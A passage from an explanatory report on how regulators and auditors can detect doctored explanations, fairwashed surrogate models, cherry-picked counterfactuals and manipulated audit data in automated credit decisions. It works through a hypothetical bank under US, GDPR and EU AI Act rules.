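The ruling therefore allows secrecy to limit what the applicant sees but not what the authority sees. This is a sensible compromise, but the authority needs the staff and skills to test a model, and it has to make sure that it has received the model that makes the decisions. A bank willing to deceive its customers might hand over a surrogate instead, which would match the bank's letters perfectly.

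Under the AI Act, bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documentation about high-risk systems through the national authorities that supervise the market. The July amendment also allows fines for companies that give misleading information to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises certain AI systems. Article 86, by contrast, covers what a company tells the person affected by a decision. It allows exceptions under EU or national law, and no ruling has yet settled how far trade secrets could justify one.

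### One doctored letter under three laws

Suppose the invented bank had to defend the same letter under each of these laws. To hide its postcode rule, it writes to applicant 7, who lives in the south and earns £44,000: "A computer model assessed your application. We refuse anyone who earns less than £45,000." The second sentence is false, because the model approved applicants 3 and 4, who live in the north and earn £41,000 and £33,000.

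Under US law, the bank would argue that income was a factor, and the principal one. Whether this is right depends on whom the rejected applicant is compared with. Applicant 6 also lives in the south and got a loan with an income of £49,000, so income explains why she succeeded and he did not. But applicant 3 got a loan with an income of £41,000, and only the postcode can explain that.

The CFPB's official interpretation limits this freedom. One method it accepts for finding the principal reasons in a credit score is to compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, factor by factor. The ten applicants earn £37,300 on average. Applicant 7 earns £6,700 more, so his income counts in his favour and only the postcode could explain the refusal. The method was designed for scores that add up points, and the bank's model works differently, but a letter that mentioned only income would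 be hard to defend.

A corrected letter could still be uninformative, since the bank would only have to add his place of residence to the list of reasons. Accurate reasons also would not settle whether the postcode rule itself is unlawful. Since the CFPB's 2026 rule, that depends on whether the bank intended the postcode as a proxy for race. Proof that the bank doctored its letters to hide the rule might help show that intention, but a bank could also hide a rule just because customers would dislike it.

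The GDPR gives applicant 7 the strongest case. His postcode is personal data, the model used it, and the letter mentions neither the postcode nor its effect. The letter also states a general rule that the bank does not apply. If the refusal was fully automated, the letter plainly fails the CJEU's test.

Article 86 would add little in that situation, because the GDPR already gives him a right to an explanation. If a loan officer made the final decision after considering the model's output, Article 86 could give him that right instead. The postcode reversed the decision, so it must be one of the decision's main elements, and an explanation that omits it should breach the article. But the bank could reply that the high-risk rules do not apply yet, or that its model is too old to be covered.

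| | US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | GDPR after the CJEU ruling | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the explanation be faithful? | Yes, about the principal factors, but not about how they counted | Yes, about which personal data the model used and how | Not explicitly |
| Who can verify it? | Federal and state regulators, and courts | Data protection authorities and courts | National authorities and courts |
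| How do trade secrets limit checking? | The applicant sees only the factors | The authority or court sees the secret information and decides what the applicant may see | Unsettled |
| Does the doctored letter break the rule? | Very probably | Yes, if the decision was fully automated | Probably, if the article applies |

A letter that breaks these rules could still go undetected. It gives applicant 7 a specific reason he can understand, and he missed the stated threshold by only £1,000, so he would probably try to earn a little more and apply again. Under all three laws, an authority would have to investigate on its own initiative or wait for a complaint from someone who has no reason to make one. An authority with access to the real model could expose the letter with one test, by changing his postcode to a northern one and seeing the refusal become an approval.

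These laws also give applicants no right to figures on how the model treats different groups. Suppose the bank published a surrogate with a small parity gap as proof of its fairness. Neither the notice rules nor the two European rights to an explanation would set a minimum fidelity for the surrogate or require the bank to publish the model's own gap. A US regulator might use the general ban on deceptive practices in consumer finance, which the CFPB's 2023 circular lists among the laws that federal and state bodies enforce. It would first need evidence that the surrogate misrepresented the model.

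## How can an auditor tell that a surrogate model has been doctored?

Suppose the lender with 2,000 applicants publishes its doctored surrogate, which shows no parity gap although the model has a gap of 20 percentage points. The auditor has the surrogate, the applicants' data and the decisions they received, but not the model.

### The limits of fidelity

An auditor can first measure the surrogate's fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the decisions. The doctored surrogate scores 88.4%. To judge whether that is suspicious, the auditor needs to know what an honest surrogate of the same kind could have scored, and the provider has no duty to disclose this. Even then, the loss of fidelity can be too small to notice when the minority or the gap is small.

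Retesting the surrogate on people the provider has never seen is no more reliable, since most doctored surrogates passed that check in the 2021 experiments by Aïvodji and colleagues. Undoctored surrogates also tend to do a little worse on new people, so a modest drop would be weak evidence of doctoring.

Both checks rely on an average, which does not show where the errors are. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) found this problem in local surrogates, which explain one decision at a time. In one experiment, a surrogate imitated its model much less accurately near the case it was supposed to explain than across the whole neighbourhood of similar cases. Most of the sampled cases were farther away, where the surrogate was more accurate, so they raised the average.

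Calculating fidelity separately for each group would not reveal the doctoring here. The doctored surrogate disagrees with the model on 116 of the 1,000 people in each group, so its fidelity is 88.4% in both. The kind of error differs, however. In group A the surrogate mostly refuses people the model approved, and in group B it mostly approves people the model refused.

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) contains a theorem that shows why the kind of error matters. If each wrong approval counts as +1 and each wrong refusal as −1, and these are averaged over everyone in each group, then group A's average minus group B's equals the surrogate's gap minus the model's gap. For the doctored surrogate, the averages are (8 − 108) ÷ 1,000 = −0.10 in group A and (108 − 8) ÷ 1,000 = +0.10 in group B. The difference is −0.20, which is the 20 points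 that the surrogate hides.

### How FRAUD-Detect works

FRAUD-Detect, the test that Shamsabadi and colleagues proposed, separates the two kinds of error:

1. Take the complainant group, with each person's data, group membership and decision from the model.
2. Run the surrogate on the same people and set its outputs beside those decisions.
3. Treat the model's decisions as the right answers and calculate four rates for each group: the share of approvals that the surrogate reproduces, the share of approvals it turns into refusals, the share of refusals it reproduces, and the share of refusals it turns into approvals.
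4. Measure how far the two groups' rates diverge.
5. If the divergence is above a chosen threshold, classify the surrogate as fairwashed.

The auditor does not need access to the black-box model, so a provider can keep the model a trade secret. The provider also cannot change the decisions to suit the audit, because people received them before the audit began.

These are the rates for the lender's two surrogates:

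| | Honest, both groups | Doctored, group A | Doctored, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals reproduced | 95% | 82% | 98% |
| Approvals turned into refusals | 5% | 18% | 2% |
| Refusals reproduced | 95% | 98% | 82% |
| Refusals turned into approvals | 5% | 2% | 18% |

Step 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of proportions would serve as a forecast of another. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain every day and it rains on 10% of days, the divergence is zero. It grows as the forecast gets worse, and it grows fastest when something the forecaster thought very rare turns out to be common. Write *a*₁ to *a*₄ for group A's four rates and *b*₁ to *b*₄ for group B's. The divergence is

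$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{4} a_i \ln\frac{a_i}{b_i}$$

The honest surrogate has the same rates in both groups, so every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and *D* = 0. For the doctored surrogate, the people the model approved contribute

$$0.82 \ln\frac{0.82}{0.98} + 0.18 \ln\frac{0.18}{0.02} \approx 0.25$$

and the people it refused contribute

$$0.98 \ln\frac{0.98}{0.82} + 0.02 \ln\frac{0.02}{0.18} \approx 0.13$$

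The total is about 0.38. (The four rates add up to 2. Software that first rescales them to add up to 1 would give half this figure, so an auditor who borrows a threshold has to know which version it was for.)

The honest surrogate scores zero even though it shows a gap of 18 points instead of 20. This is deliberate, because evenly spread errors do not suggest tampering. The test also works when one group is small, since it uses rates within each group. For example, the surrogate with 98% fidelity wrongly approved 40 of the 120 people in a small minority whom the lender's model had refused. Its divergence is 0.41, higher than that of the surrogate with 88.4% fidelity.

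### Results on real data

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested FRAUD-Detect on three datasets: census income, Portuguese bank marketing and Florida recidivism (the COMPAS data). They used four kinds of black-box model and two kinds of surrogate, logistic regressions and decision trees, and repeated each experiment on ten random splits of the data. In general, the smaller the gap a surrogate displayed, the higher its divergence. They give the example of a decision tree explaining a random forest on the COMPAS data, where halving the displayed gap quadrupled the divergence.

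The average divergences in their appendix are less encouraging. The appendix reports them at two strengths of doctoring, labelled 5% and 50% fairwashing. The table shows the lowest and highest averages across the eight combinations of model and surrogate.

| Data | Models' parity gap | Divergence at 5% | Divergence at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.21–0.27 | 0.101–0.170 | 0.164–0.261 |
| Census income | 0.12–0.17 | 0.128–0.154 | 0.148–0.213 |
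| Bank marketing | 0.07–0.10 | 0.033–0.053 | 0.034–0.059 |

On the COMPAS data, the stronger doctoring raised the average divergence by a factor of 1.4 to 2. On the marketing data it made almost no difference, and the average fell slightly for one combination. The marketing models had smaller gaps to begin with, so a surrogate could hide most of the disparity with fairly small differences in its error rates.

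No single threshold would work for all three datasets. A threshold of 0.1 is below every COMPAS average, even for the lightest doctoring, and above every marketing average, even for the heavier doctoring. The paper's appendix derives a range of possible thresholds, but the formulas use the model's gap and the surrogate's error rates, so the range differs for every surrogate. An auditor would accuse more honest providers at the low end of the range and miss more dishonest ones at the high end.

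A provider may also know about the test and design its surrogate to pass. Shamsabadi and colleagues measured how fair a high-fidelity surrogate could look and still pass. For one COMPAS model with a parity gap of 0.214, a surrogate with no gap could pass when the test's threshold was 0.2, but when it was 0.1, the fairest-looking surrogate that passed had a gap of 0.107.

They count this as evidence that the test is robust, and it is in the sense that a provider who wants to pass has to show part of its gap, and more of it when the threshold is lower. But a threshold of 0.1 still lets this provider hide half of its gap. For the same kind of model and surrogate, the average divergence was 0.101 at the 5% level and 0.164 at the 50% level, so a threshold of 0.1 would catch many barely altered surrogates and 0.2 would miss many heavily altered ones. On the census data, a provider might be able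 to show a smaller gap than the results suggest, because the researchers' method did not find the smallest possible one.

### False alarms

An honest surrogate can also have very uneven errors. Suppose the bank in the invented city explains its model with a single income threshold, and its analysts choose the one with the highest fidelity. That threshold is £32,000, which matches the model's decision for nine of the ten applicants. The exception is applicant 7, from group B, whom the model refused despite an income of £44,000. The rule has a parity gap of 0.4, compared with the model's 0.6, and a divergence of 0.29.

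Ten people are too few for a real audit, but a city of a million with the same pattern would produce the same 0.29. The analysts only maximised fidelity. Their rule errs in one group because the model requires different incomes in the two halves of the city, and a single threshold can match only one of them.

*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) studied such innocent causes with simulations and the census data. It examined only LIME's explanations of single decisions. Differences in fidelity between groups grew when the same inputs predicted different outcomes in each group, much as in the invented city, and when the black-box model lacked an input that affected the outcome. Surrogates for whole populations may behave differently, but they also have difficulty fitting one simple rule to two groups.

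Balagopalan and colleagues measured how much fidelity differs between groups in undoctored surrogates of that second type. They trained decision trees and generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input, to imitate models that predict income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Average fidelity differed between groups by 0.1 to 7.4 percentage points. The bar exam data, which had five racial groups, produced the largest differences. Training the decision trees on equal numbers from each group did not reliably reduce the difference, and in one case made it considerably larger.

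The differences tended to be largest for the least fair models, which are the ones people complain about. This is a problem for FRAUD-Detect, because an auditor who investigates a discriminatory model should expect uneven errors even when the provider has explained the model in good faith.

For example, suppose an honest surrogate reproduces 97% of both approvals and refusals in group A but only 90% of each in group B. The divergence is 0.07 with group A first in the formula and 0.11 with group B first, both above every marketing average in the table. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* likewise notes that large differences in fidelity between groups can suggest fairwashing, but that some difference is inevitable with any imperfect surrogate.

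Small complainant groups make the problem worse. Shamsabadi and colleagues had about 1,000 people or more in each test. If only 20 of the complainants from group B had received approvals, a surrogate that reproduces 95% of approvals would have a 36% chance of reproducing all 20. Group B's rate of wrong refusals would then be zero, and since the formula divides by that rate, a single wrong refusal in group A would make the divergence infinite. The researchers saw such jumps in some of their runs, although those surrogates were heavily doctored.

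The divergence also doesn't show which group the surrogate's errors favour. If the errors in the lender's doctored surrogate favoured group A instead, it would show a gap of 32 points rather than 20, and the divergence would still be 0.38. An auditor can rule this case out by checking that the surrogate's gap is smaller than the model's.

A better threshold might come from the complainants' own data. The auditor already has their details and the model's decisions, which are enough to fit an honest surrogate of the same kind as the provider's. If the auditor's logistic regression has a divergence of 0.09, a figure of 0.10 for the provider's would need little explanation. A figure of 0.38 would need explaining, particularly if the provider's surrogate also has lower fidelity. The auditor should repeat this on random subsets of the complainants to see how much the figures vary by chance. In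 2021, Aïvodji and colleagues suggested a more ambitious version, training a classifier on many pairs of honest and doctored surrogates to recognise the patterns that doctoring leaves, but they did not build one.

### What the test adds to the model's own gap

An auditor who can run FRAUD-Detect usually doesn't need it to find out whether the model treats the groups differently. The test requires each complainant's group and the model's decision about them, and the auditor can calculate the parity gap from that data without using a surrogate.

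The test provides useful evidence about the explanation, which a regulator may want when deciding whether the surrogate misled people, whether to trust the provider's other explanations, and whether to look for intent. Comparing the two gaps is a start, but Shamsabadi and colleagues rightly object that the gaps can differ for innocent reasons. Evenly spread errors alone can shrink the lender's displayed gap from 20 points to 14, and the divergence would correctly be zero.

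But uneven errors can be innocent too, as the bank's income rule showed, so the divergence does not settle the question of intent either. It does rule out evenly spread error. An auditor could make this information easier to read by splitting the missing part of the gap in two. Of the 20 points that the doctored surrogate hides, ordinary shrinkage accounts for 4 and uneven errors for 16. Unlike the divergence, this split shows whether the uneven errors shrink or widen the gap, and a court would probably find "16 of the 20 missing points" easier to weigh than "a divergence of 0.38".

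Honest surrogates give some idea of how large a misstatement should look suspicious. In tests by Balagopalan and colleagues, the surrogates' average signed errors differed between the two groups by 0.1 to 4.9 points. By their theorem, that difference is how far a surrogate misstates the gap between the groups. A surrogate that hides 16 points of the gap is far outside this range. One that shows a 10-point gap as 5 points is barely outside it, and an auditor would have trouble proving that anyone had doctored it.

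The test may be most useful when the complainants are all people the model refused. The experiments used random samples of each dataset, but people who got their loans seldom complain. If the model approved nobody in the sample, the auditor cannot calculate the model's gap in approval rates, and the first two rates in FRAUD-Detect are undefined. The auditor can still calculate the other two, and would find that the lender's surrogate wrongly approves 18% of refused applicants from group B but only 2% from group A, a divergence of 0.13. The auditor could then ask the lender why, by its own published account of the model, nearly a fifth of the complainants from group B should have got their loans.

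FRAUD-Detect cannot catch a surrogate that is false only about the model's reasons. When the bank's model used race and its surrogate used postcodes, the two agreed on every real applicant, so the error rates and the divergence were all zero. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a similar limit in language models, where researchers often study an open model as a stand-in for a closed one. It found that two models can agree in their predictions while relying on different parts of the input, and it recommends validating a surrogate for the kind of claim it will be used to support. An auditor who compares only outputs can therefore draw conclusions about who gets approved, but not about why.

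### Later work

No independent group appears to have published a replication of FRAUD-Detect, so the evidence for it still comes only from its inventors' tests on three widely used datasets. Researchers have since developed tests for other kinds of manipulation. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) introduces AXE, a method for scoring feature attributions. In a recreation of a known manipulation that makes SHAP and LIME rate a discriminatory input as unimportant, AXE always scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones. This result is cleaner than FRAUD-Detect's, but it comes from a simulation in which the researchers knew the correct answer.

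Other work examines the answers that the provider gives an auditor, rather than the surrogate. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) has the auditor bring its own labelled data. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) consider a platform that runs a discriminatory system for its users but connects a compliant model to the interface that auditors query. An auditor with only that interface cannot detect the switch, so the researchers add a second source of data that the platform does not control. FRAUD-Detect has the same weakness if the auditor gets the complainants' decisions from the provider. A dishonest lender could send the surrogate's outputs in place of the real decisions, and the surrogate would then appear to match them perfectly. The auditor should therefore collect the decisions from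 the complainants' own letters.

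## How can an auditor check explanations and data that the provider selects?

Complainants' letters record the real decisions, but the provider chose the explanation in each letter. For example, the doctored letter says the bank refuses anyone who earns less than £45,000. Everything applicant 7 can check fits this explanation, because he earns £44,000 and the bank refused him.

### Why one explanation cannot be verified

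In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare this situation to that of a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. He hides this by giving another reason, such as their white shoes. A person he turns away can see that their own shoes are white, but not whether he turns away everyone who wears white shoes.

Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a single explanation from a model on someone else's computer can never prove that the model ignored prohibited features. Whatever the model decided about an applicant, half of all possible rules that use only permitted features give the same decision, because every rule that refuses her has an opposite that approves her. She cannot tell whether the provider used the rule in its explanation or came up with it afterwards.

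An auditor can expose the lie by finding a second case that contradicts it. If someone else wearing white shoes is let in, the shoes were not the reason. Applicant 3, who got a loan on £41,000, disproves the bank's letter in the same way. But this works only when the explanation states a rule that applies to everyone. If the letter had given only "income" as the principal reason, applicant 3's loan would not contradict it.

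Le Merrer and Trédan call two inputs an "incoherent pair" if they have the same permitted features but receive different decisions. A model has at least one such pair if it relies on prohibited features, and none if it ignores them. Testing every possible input would therefore show whether a model relies on prohibited features, but with dozens of features there are far too many inputs to try.

To estimate how much effort a more limited search would take, the researchers trained 30 small neural networks on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 bank customers. For each of 50 customers, they replaced the values of four features they treated as prohibited with those of the other 49, and counted how often the decision changed.

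| Feature changed | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed for 99% confidence, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 |
| Foreigner or not | 2.27% | 301 |
| All four together | 4.25% | 160 |

The last column looks too high. If a share *p* of pairs is incoherent, the chance of finding none in *n* random pairs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 1% after about 106 pairs for all four features and about 1,700 for sex and marital status. Either way, a single applicant cannot send the bank enough invented applications to run this search. The bank could also limit or block repeated queries.

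The search is much shorter when a model discriminates heavily. Suppose a model never approves someone from group B whom it would have refused as a member of group A. The share of incoherent pairs is then the difference between the approval rates for the group A and group B versions of the applicants. If that difference is 20 percentage points, 21 pairs give a 99% chance of finding at least one incoherent pair. But the tester has to change a feature that the model uses. If the bank's model uses postcodes rather than race and the tester changes only race, every pair will be coherent.

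The test cases also need to be realistic. When Le Merrer and Trédan assigned random values to prohibited features, 8.09% of decisions changed, but they warn that a provider might recognise such artificial profiles as a test. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that these two attribution tools can report no reliance on race for a model that decides real cases by race alone. An auditor should therefore compare an attribution tool's output with the decisions that real people received.

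### Counterfactuals picked from a longer list

A provider can also mislead people with explanations that are all true. Applicant 7 would have got the loan if he had earned £1,000 more, and also if he had lived in the north of the city. The bank will probably prefer to tell him about his income.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* precisely defines this kind of selection. A provider's models and methods produce a set of possible counterfactuals, and the provider has a criterion for ranking them, such as changing as few features as possible. A counterfactual is cherry-picked if the provider shows it even though another ranks higher. In the paper's example, a lender that says it prefers fewer changes tells a woman that she needed €10,000 more income and two more years of work, even though a single change, being male, would have been enough.

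The bank might be innocent by this definition. Both of applicant 7's counterfactuals change one feature, so they tie, and whether the bank is innocent depends on how it breaks ties. The researchers treat frequent ties as a sign that the criterion is too weak.

An auditor also sees only the criterion that the provider states. The provider may really have used another one, or tried several methods and kept quiet about the results it disliked. The researchers call this "omittance" and consider three levels of access:

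| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full | the stated model, method and criterion, with code and random seeds | whether the explanations follow the stated procedure |
| Partial | some of these, for example the code without the seeds | whether the explanations are broadly consistent with what is known |
| Explanations only | the explanations people received | very little |

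Even with full access, an auditor can't rule out that the provider left out results from other runs. Rerunning the code with the same random seed (the starting number that makes a program's random choices repeatable) shows that the code can produce the explanation, but not that the provider ran it only once.

The researchers tested an audit with full access on census data, using DiCE, a popular program for generating counterfactuals. Their simulated provider ran DiCE with ten seeds for each person and avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to choose the counterfactual closest to the person's real data, ten cases were enough for the auditor to catch it. When it claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, the auditor found no evidence of manipulation in the first ten cases, but found it in eight of the first 100.

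That result is a good argument for larger audits. If 8% of cases are revealing, an auditor who checks ten random cases will miss them all 43% of the time. The auditor would need to check 36 cases for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

An auditor with partial access might look for explanations of suspiciously poor quality, but this did not work. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over the same 500 people. One run in each pair could change any feature, and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so it looked better by that measure. DiCE stops at the first counterfactual that works, so its results depend heavily on chance, and changing the seed often had a larger effect than hiding the sensitive features.

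An auditor who sees only the explanations can catch a false account only if the explanations contradict what the provider says about its model. Suppose the provider says its model adds up weighted points, but its letters tell women that a higher income would have helped and men that a lower one would have. Such a model can't do both, so something in the provider's account is false. A provider can avoid being caught this way by saying nothing about its model.

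The researchers conclude that regulators should limit the provider's choices in advance instead of trying to detect abuse afterwards. In banking, for example, a shared standard could fix the method, the ranking criterion and the seeds. A regulator could go further and require the bank to list every change that would have reversed its decision on its own, in which case applicant 7's letter would have to mention his postcode.

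### Samples that the provider supplies

An auditor who measures decisions instead of relying on explanations still needs data, which often comes from the provider. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) study a provider that gives the auditor only part of its records. They assume that a supervisory authority can see the full records and test whether the auditor's sample is representative.

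An authority can test the provider's sample by drawing many random samples of the same size from the full records and measuring how much each one differs from those records. If the provider's sample differs more than 95% of the random ones do, the authority rejects it.

Manipulation is harder to detect in a small sample. The lender with 2,000 applicants approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Suppose it hands over 100 cases from each group, with 55 approvals in group A and 45 in group B. The gap is 10 points instead of 20, but the authority accepts the sample because about one random sample in seven would be at least that far from the truth. If the lender hands over 200 cases from each group, again with approval rates of 55% and 45%, the authority rejects the sample because only about one random sample in 40 would be that far off.

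Lafargue and colleagues measured how fair a sample could look without failing any of seven tests. They used the impact ratio, which should be at least 0.8 under the 80% rule. The table shows four of their seven datasets.

| Data | True ratio | Highest undetected ratio, 10% sample | Highest undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, older data | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Census income, newer data | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
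| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |
| Bank account fraud (simulated) | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Neither sample size could make the older census data look compliant, but three of the seven datasets reached a ratio of 0.8 even with a 20% sample. Two of these started fairly close to 0.8. The third was the fraud data, where only about 1% of cases are positive, so changing a few of them greatly affects the ratio. These are worst cases, because the simulated provider knew which tests to expect and could pick the best of many samples.

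An authority with the full records can calculate the true ratio directly from them, so the tests serve mainly to show whether the provider misled the auditor. The simplest safeguard is for the auditor to choose the sample, which Lafargue and colleagues also recommend. Neither measure helps if the full records are false.

### Comparing the provider's answers with outside data

A provider that lets the auditor query its model, instead of handing over records, could give the auditor different answers from those it gives customers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* cites two relevant episodes at Meta. Researchers found errors in data the company had shared with them, and a later study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm drew criticism because the algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study. Neither episode proves that Meta intended to deceive.

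The paper considers an auditor who has collected cases with known correct answers. The auditor checks whether the provider's answers look fair and whether they are accurate enough to come from a working model. If the provider has altered many answers to make them look fair, they should be less accurate.

This requires the auditor to keep the cases secret. The researchers prove that a provider that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest. The cases must also show a gap between the groups. If they don't, answers altered to close a gap in the model's decisions will fit the cases well, and the auditor cannot detect the change.

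In the experiments, manipulation could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Larger audits of up to 5,000 queries solved the problem only for the easy task of judging whether a celebrity in a photograph was smiling. Unmanipulated models make few mistakes on such a task, so altered answers stand out. When unmanipulated models are wrong about 10% to 20% of the time, the auditor has to tolerate that many errors, and a provider can hide its alterations among them. Loans are likely to be a hard case because repayment is difficult to predict and nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

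An auditor who knows the real decisions can compare the provider's answers with them and does not have to judge accuracy. *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) compares the answers a platform gives through its official interface for auditors with data collected from its public website. The method assumes the platform has not manipulated the website data.

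They simulated a video platform that pays a third of its creators ten times as much per view as the rest, and falsely tells auditors that a fifth of these favoured creators get the ordinary rate. This was enough for the platform to pass the fairness test. With about 200 queries, an auditor had a 96% chance of finding at least one inconsistency, and could also estimate fairness to within a 10% margin of error.

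Their main theorem shows that if outside data is good enough to verify every answer from the official interface, the auditor can do the whole audit with that data alone, so an auditor who needs the interface cannot verify all of its answers. In practice, though, a modest amount of outside data can catch a provider lying about a much larger set.

To hide its 20-point gap completely, the lender would have to falsify at least 10% of the decisions it reports. An auditor who compared 29 randomly chosen letters with the lender's answers would have a 95% chance of finding a mismatch. The selection has to be random because if the auditor collects letters only from people who complained, nearly all will be refusals, and the auditor will miss approvals that the lender reported as refusals.

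### Changing the model after the audit

A provider can answer every query truthfully and then replace the model. Verma, Padala and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much harm this could do if the new model must give the same decisions as the old one on the cases the auditor saw. They assume that the provider can use any model, including one that memorises a decision for each person.

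Let *N* be the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap. These are the people it refused in the favoured group and the people it approved in the other group. Let *B* be the number of cases the auditor can check, and *s* the size of the larger group. Then the company can always increase the gap by at least

$$\frac{N-B}{s}$$

The lender refused 400 people in group A and approved 400 in group B, so *N* is 800. If the auditor checks 200 of these 800 people, the gap can grow by (800 − 200) ÷ 1,000 = 60 points, from 20 to 80. A random sample of 200 applicants would include only about 80 of them, so the gap could reach 92 points.

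A company is unlikely to widen the gap as far as these figures allow. In the tests by Verma and colleagues, which used ordinary logistic regressions and neural networks, the gap grew by less than the formula allows for a company with unlimited freedom. A lender that widened its gap to 80 points would also have to refuse most of the group B applicants it used to approve, and those applicants would notice. Still, the result shows that passing an audit once guarantees little about a company's later decisions. The auditor can check those decisions by collecting new letters after the audit and measuring the gap again.

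### Cryptographic proofs

Le Merrer and Trédan suggested that cryptography might make explanations verifiable. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage system that does this for LIME.

1. The bank publishes a commitment to its model. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the model's numerical weights but would not match a model with different weights.
2. Each applicant receives a decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets the applicant's computer confirm that the decision and the explanation both came from the committed model, without learning the weights.

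The model can therefore remain a trade secret, and the bank cannot use one model for decisions and another for explanations. The system also stops the bank from rerunning LIME until it gets a result it likes. The bank fixes one random number in advance, the applicant supplies another, and the two numbers together determine the altered copies of the case that LIME uses.

With standard LIME and small neural networks, creating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes, and checking it took at most 0.12 seconds. A variant that first looks for the nearest case with the opposite decision took nearly five minutes per proof. The networks had only two layers of 16 units, so these times are weak evidence of how long proofs would take for a large model.

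The proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly, but not that LIME's result is faithful or that the model is fair. The bank could train a model to make biased decisions while producing innocent-looking explanations, and every proof would still be valid. Yadav and colleagues point out that preventing this would require a further proof about how the bank trained the model. The bank could also commit to LIME settings that suit it, such as how similar the altered copies must be to the original.

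Some of these gaps would close if a regulator chose the explanation method and settings, and the bank then had to prove that it had used them. Cryptographers have also developed methods for proving that a secret model meets a fairness standard. A regulator would learn more from such a proof than from one about explanations. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* describes such methods as intrusive, technically restrictive and not yet adopted.

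### Should accountability rest on post-hoc explanations at all?

Some researchers think providers could avoid the problem that makes all this checking necessary. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices, and that people should design models they can understand in the first place. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further, expressing doubt that a black-box model is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision. It also criticizes most people who use machine learning for never trying to build a readable model.

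A readable model has no separate explanation for the provider to cherry-pick. If the bank had to publish its real rule, applicant 7 would see both postcode thresholds. The bail experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani supports this view, because hardly anyone who saw the discriminatory model itself was willing to deploy it.

But a readable model can still discriminate. If it uses postcodes, for example, a reader has to know that postcodes correlate with race to see the problem. Someone must also check that the published model is the one in use. The claim that readable models can always match black boxes is harder to assess, because it has to be tested on each task. The Rashomon effect gives it some support, since a large set of equally accurate models may well include a readable one. A sensible compromise would be to require a lender to show that it tried to build a readable model and how much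 accuracy it would have lost by using one.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the same thing, from adversarial ones. An engineer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation, but a bank that expects a refused applicant to challenge its decision wants an explanation that is hard to challenge. Because many explanations fit the same decision, the bank can choose one that suits it without anyone noticing. Bordt and colleagues therefore call post-hoc explanations "pointless or even harmful" in adversarial settings.

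They also argue that testing the explanations does not solve the problem. An auditor with little access can at most check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision. An auditor with enough access to do more could test the decisions directly and would not need the explanation. The theorem about official interfaces has the same structure as this argument, and the same objection applies to FRAUD-Detect.

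Bordt and colleagues warn that excluding black-box models from all high-risk uses, including health care, might unduly hinder innovation, and they do not call for a general ban. They think whether a black box is acceptable depends on how well outsiders can examine it. If society is unwilling to leave the provider any discretion, the only solution is to require interpretable or otherwise constrained models.

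Yadav and colleagues accept this diagnosis but present their proofs as a step towards making explanations usable between parties with opposing interests. The proofs answer part of the objection by preventing a bank from swapping models or rerunning the explanation method. They do not remove the ambiguity that Bordt and colleagues see as the root of the problem, because a correctly computed LIME explanation is still one of many possible accounts of the decision. Somebody has to justify treating it as the official one.

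Direct testing avoids that ambiguity, at least for a regulator who wants to know how the model treats different groups. The auditor can calculate the parity gap from real decisions without knowing how the model works. The main difficulties are that the auditor needs to know or estimate each person's group and that small samples give rough answers. With 100 randomly chosen applicants from each group, the estimate of the lender's 20-point gap would usually fall between 7 and 33 points.

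An auditor also cannot tell from a gap alone what caused it. The lender's 20-point gap might come from race, postcodes or a real difference in incomes. A paired test can establish a cause, but only among the details the tester thinks to change. None of this tells applicant 7 why he was refused, which he is entitled to know.

Explanations can still help with both problems if the auditor treats them as claims to test. An auditor who looks for approved applicants below the threshold in the bank's letter will find applicants 3 and 4. Both live in the north, so the auditor will know to change the postcode next.
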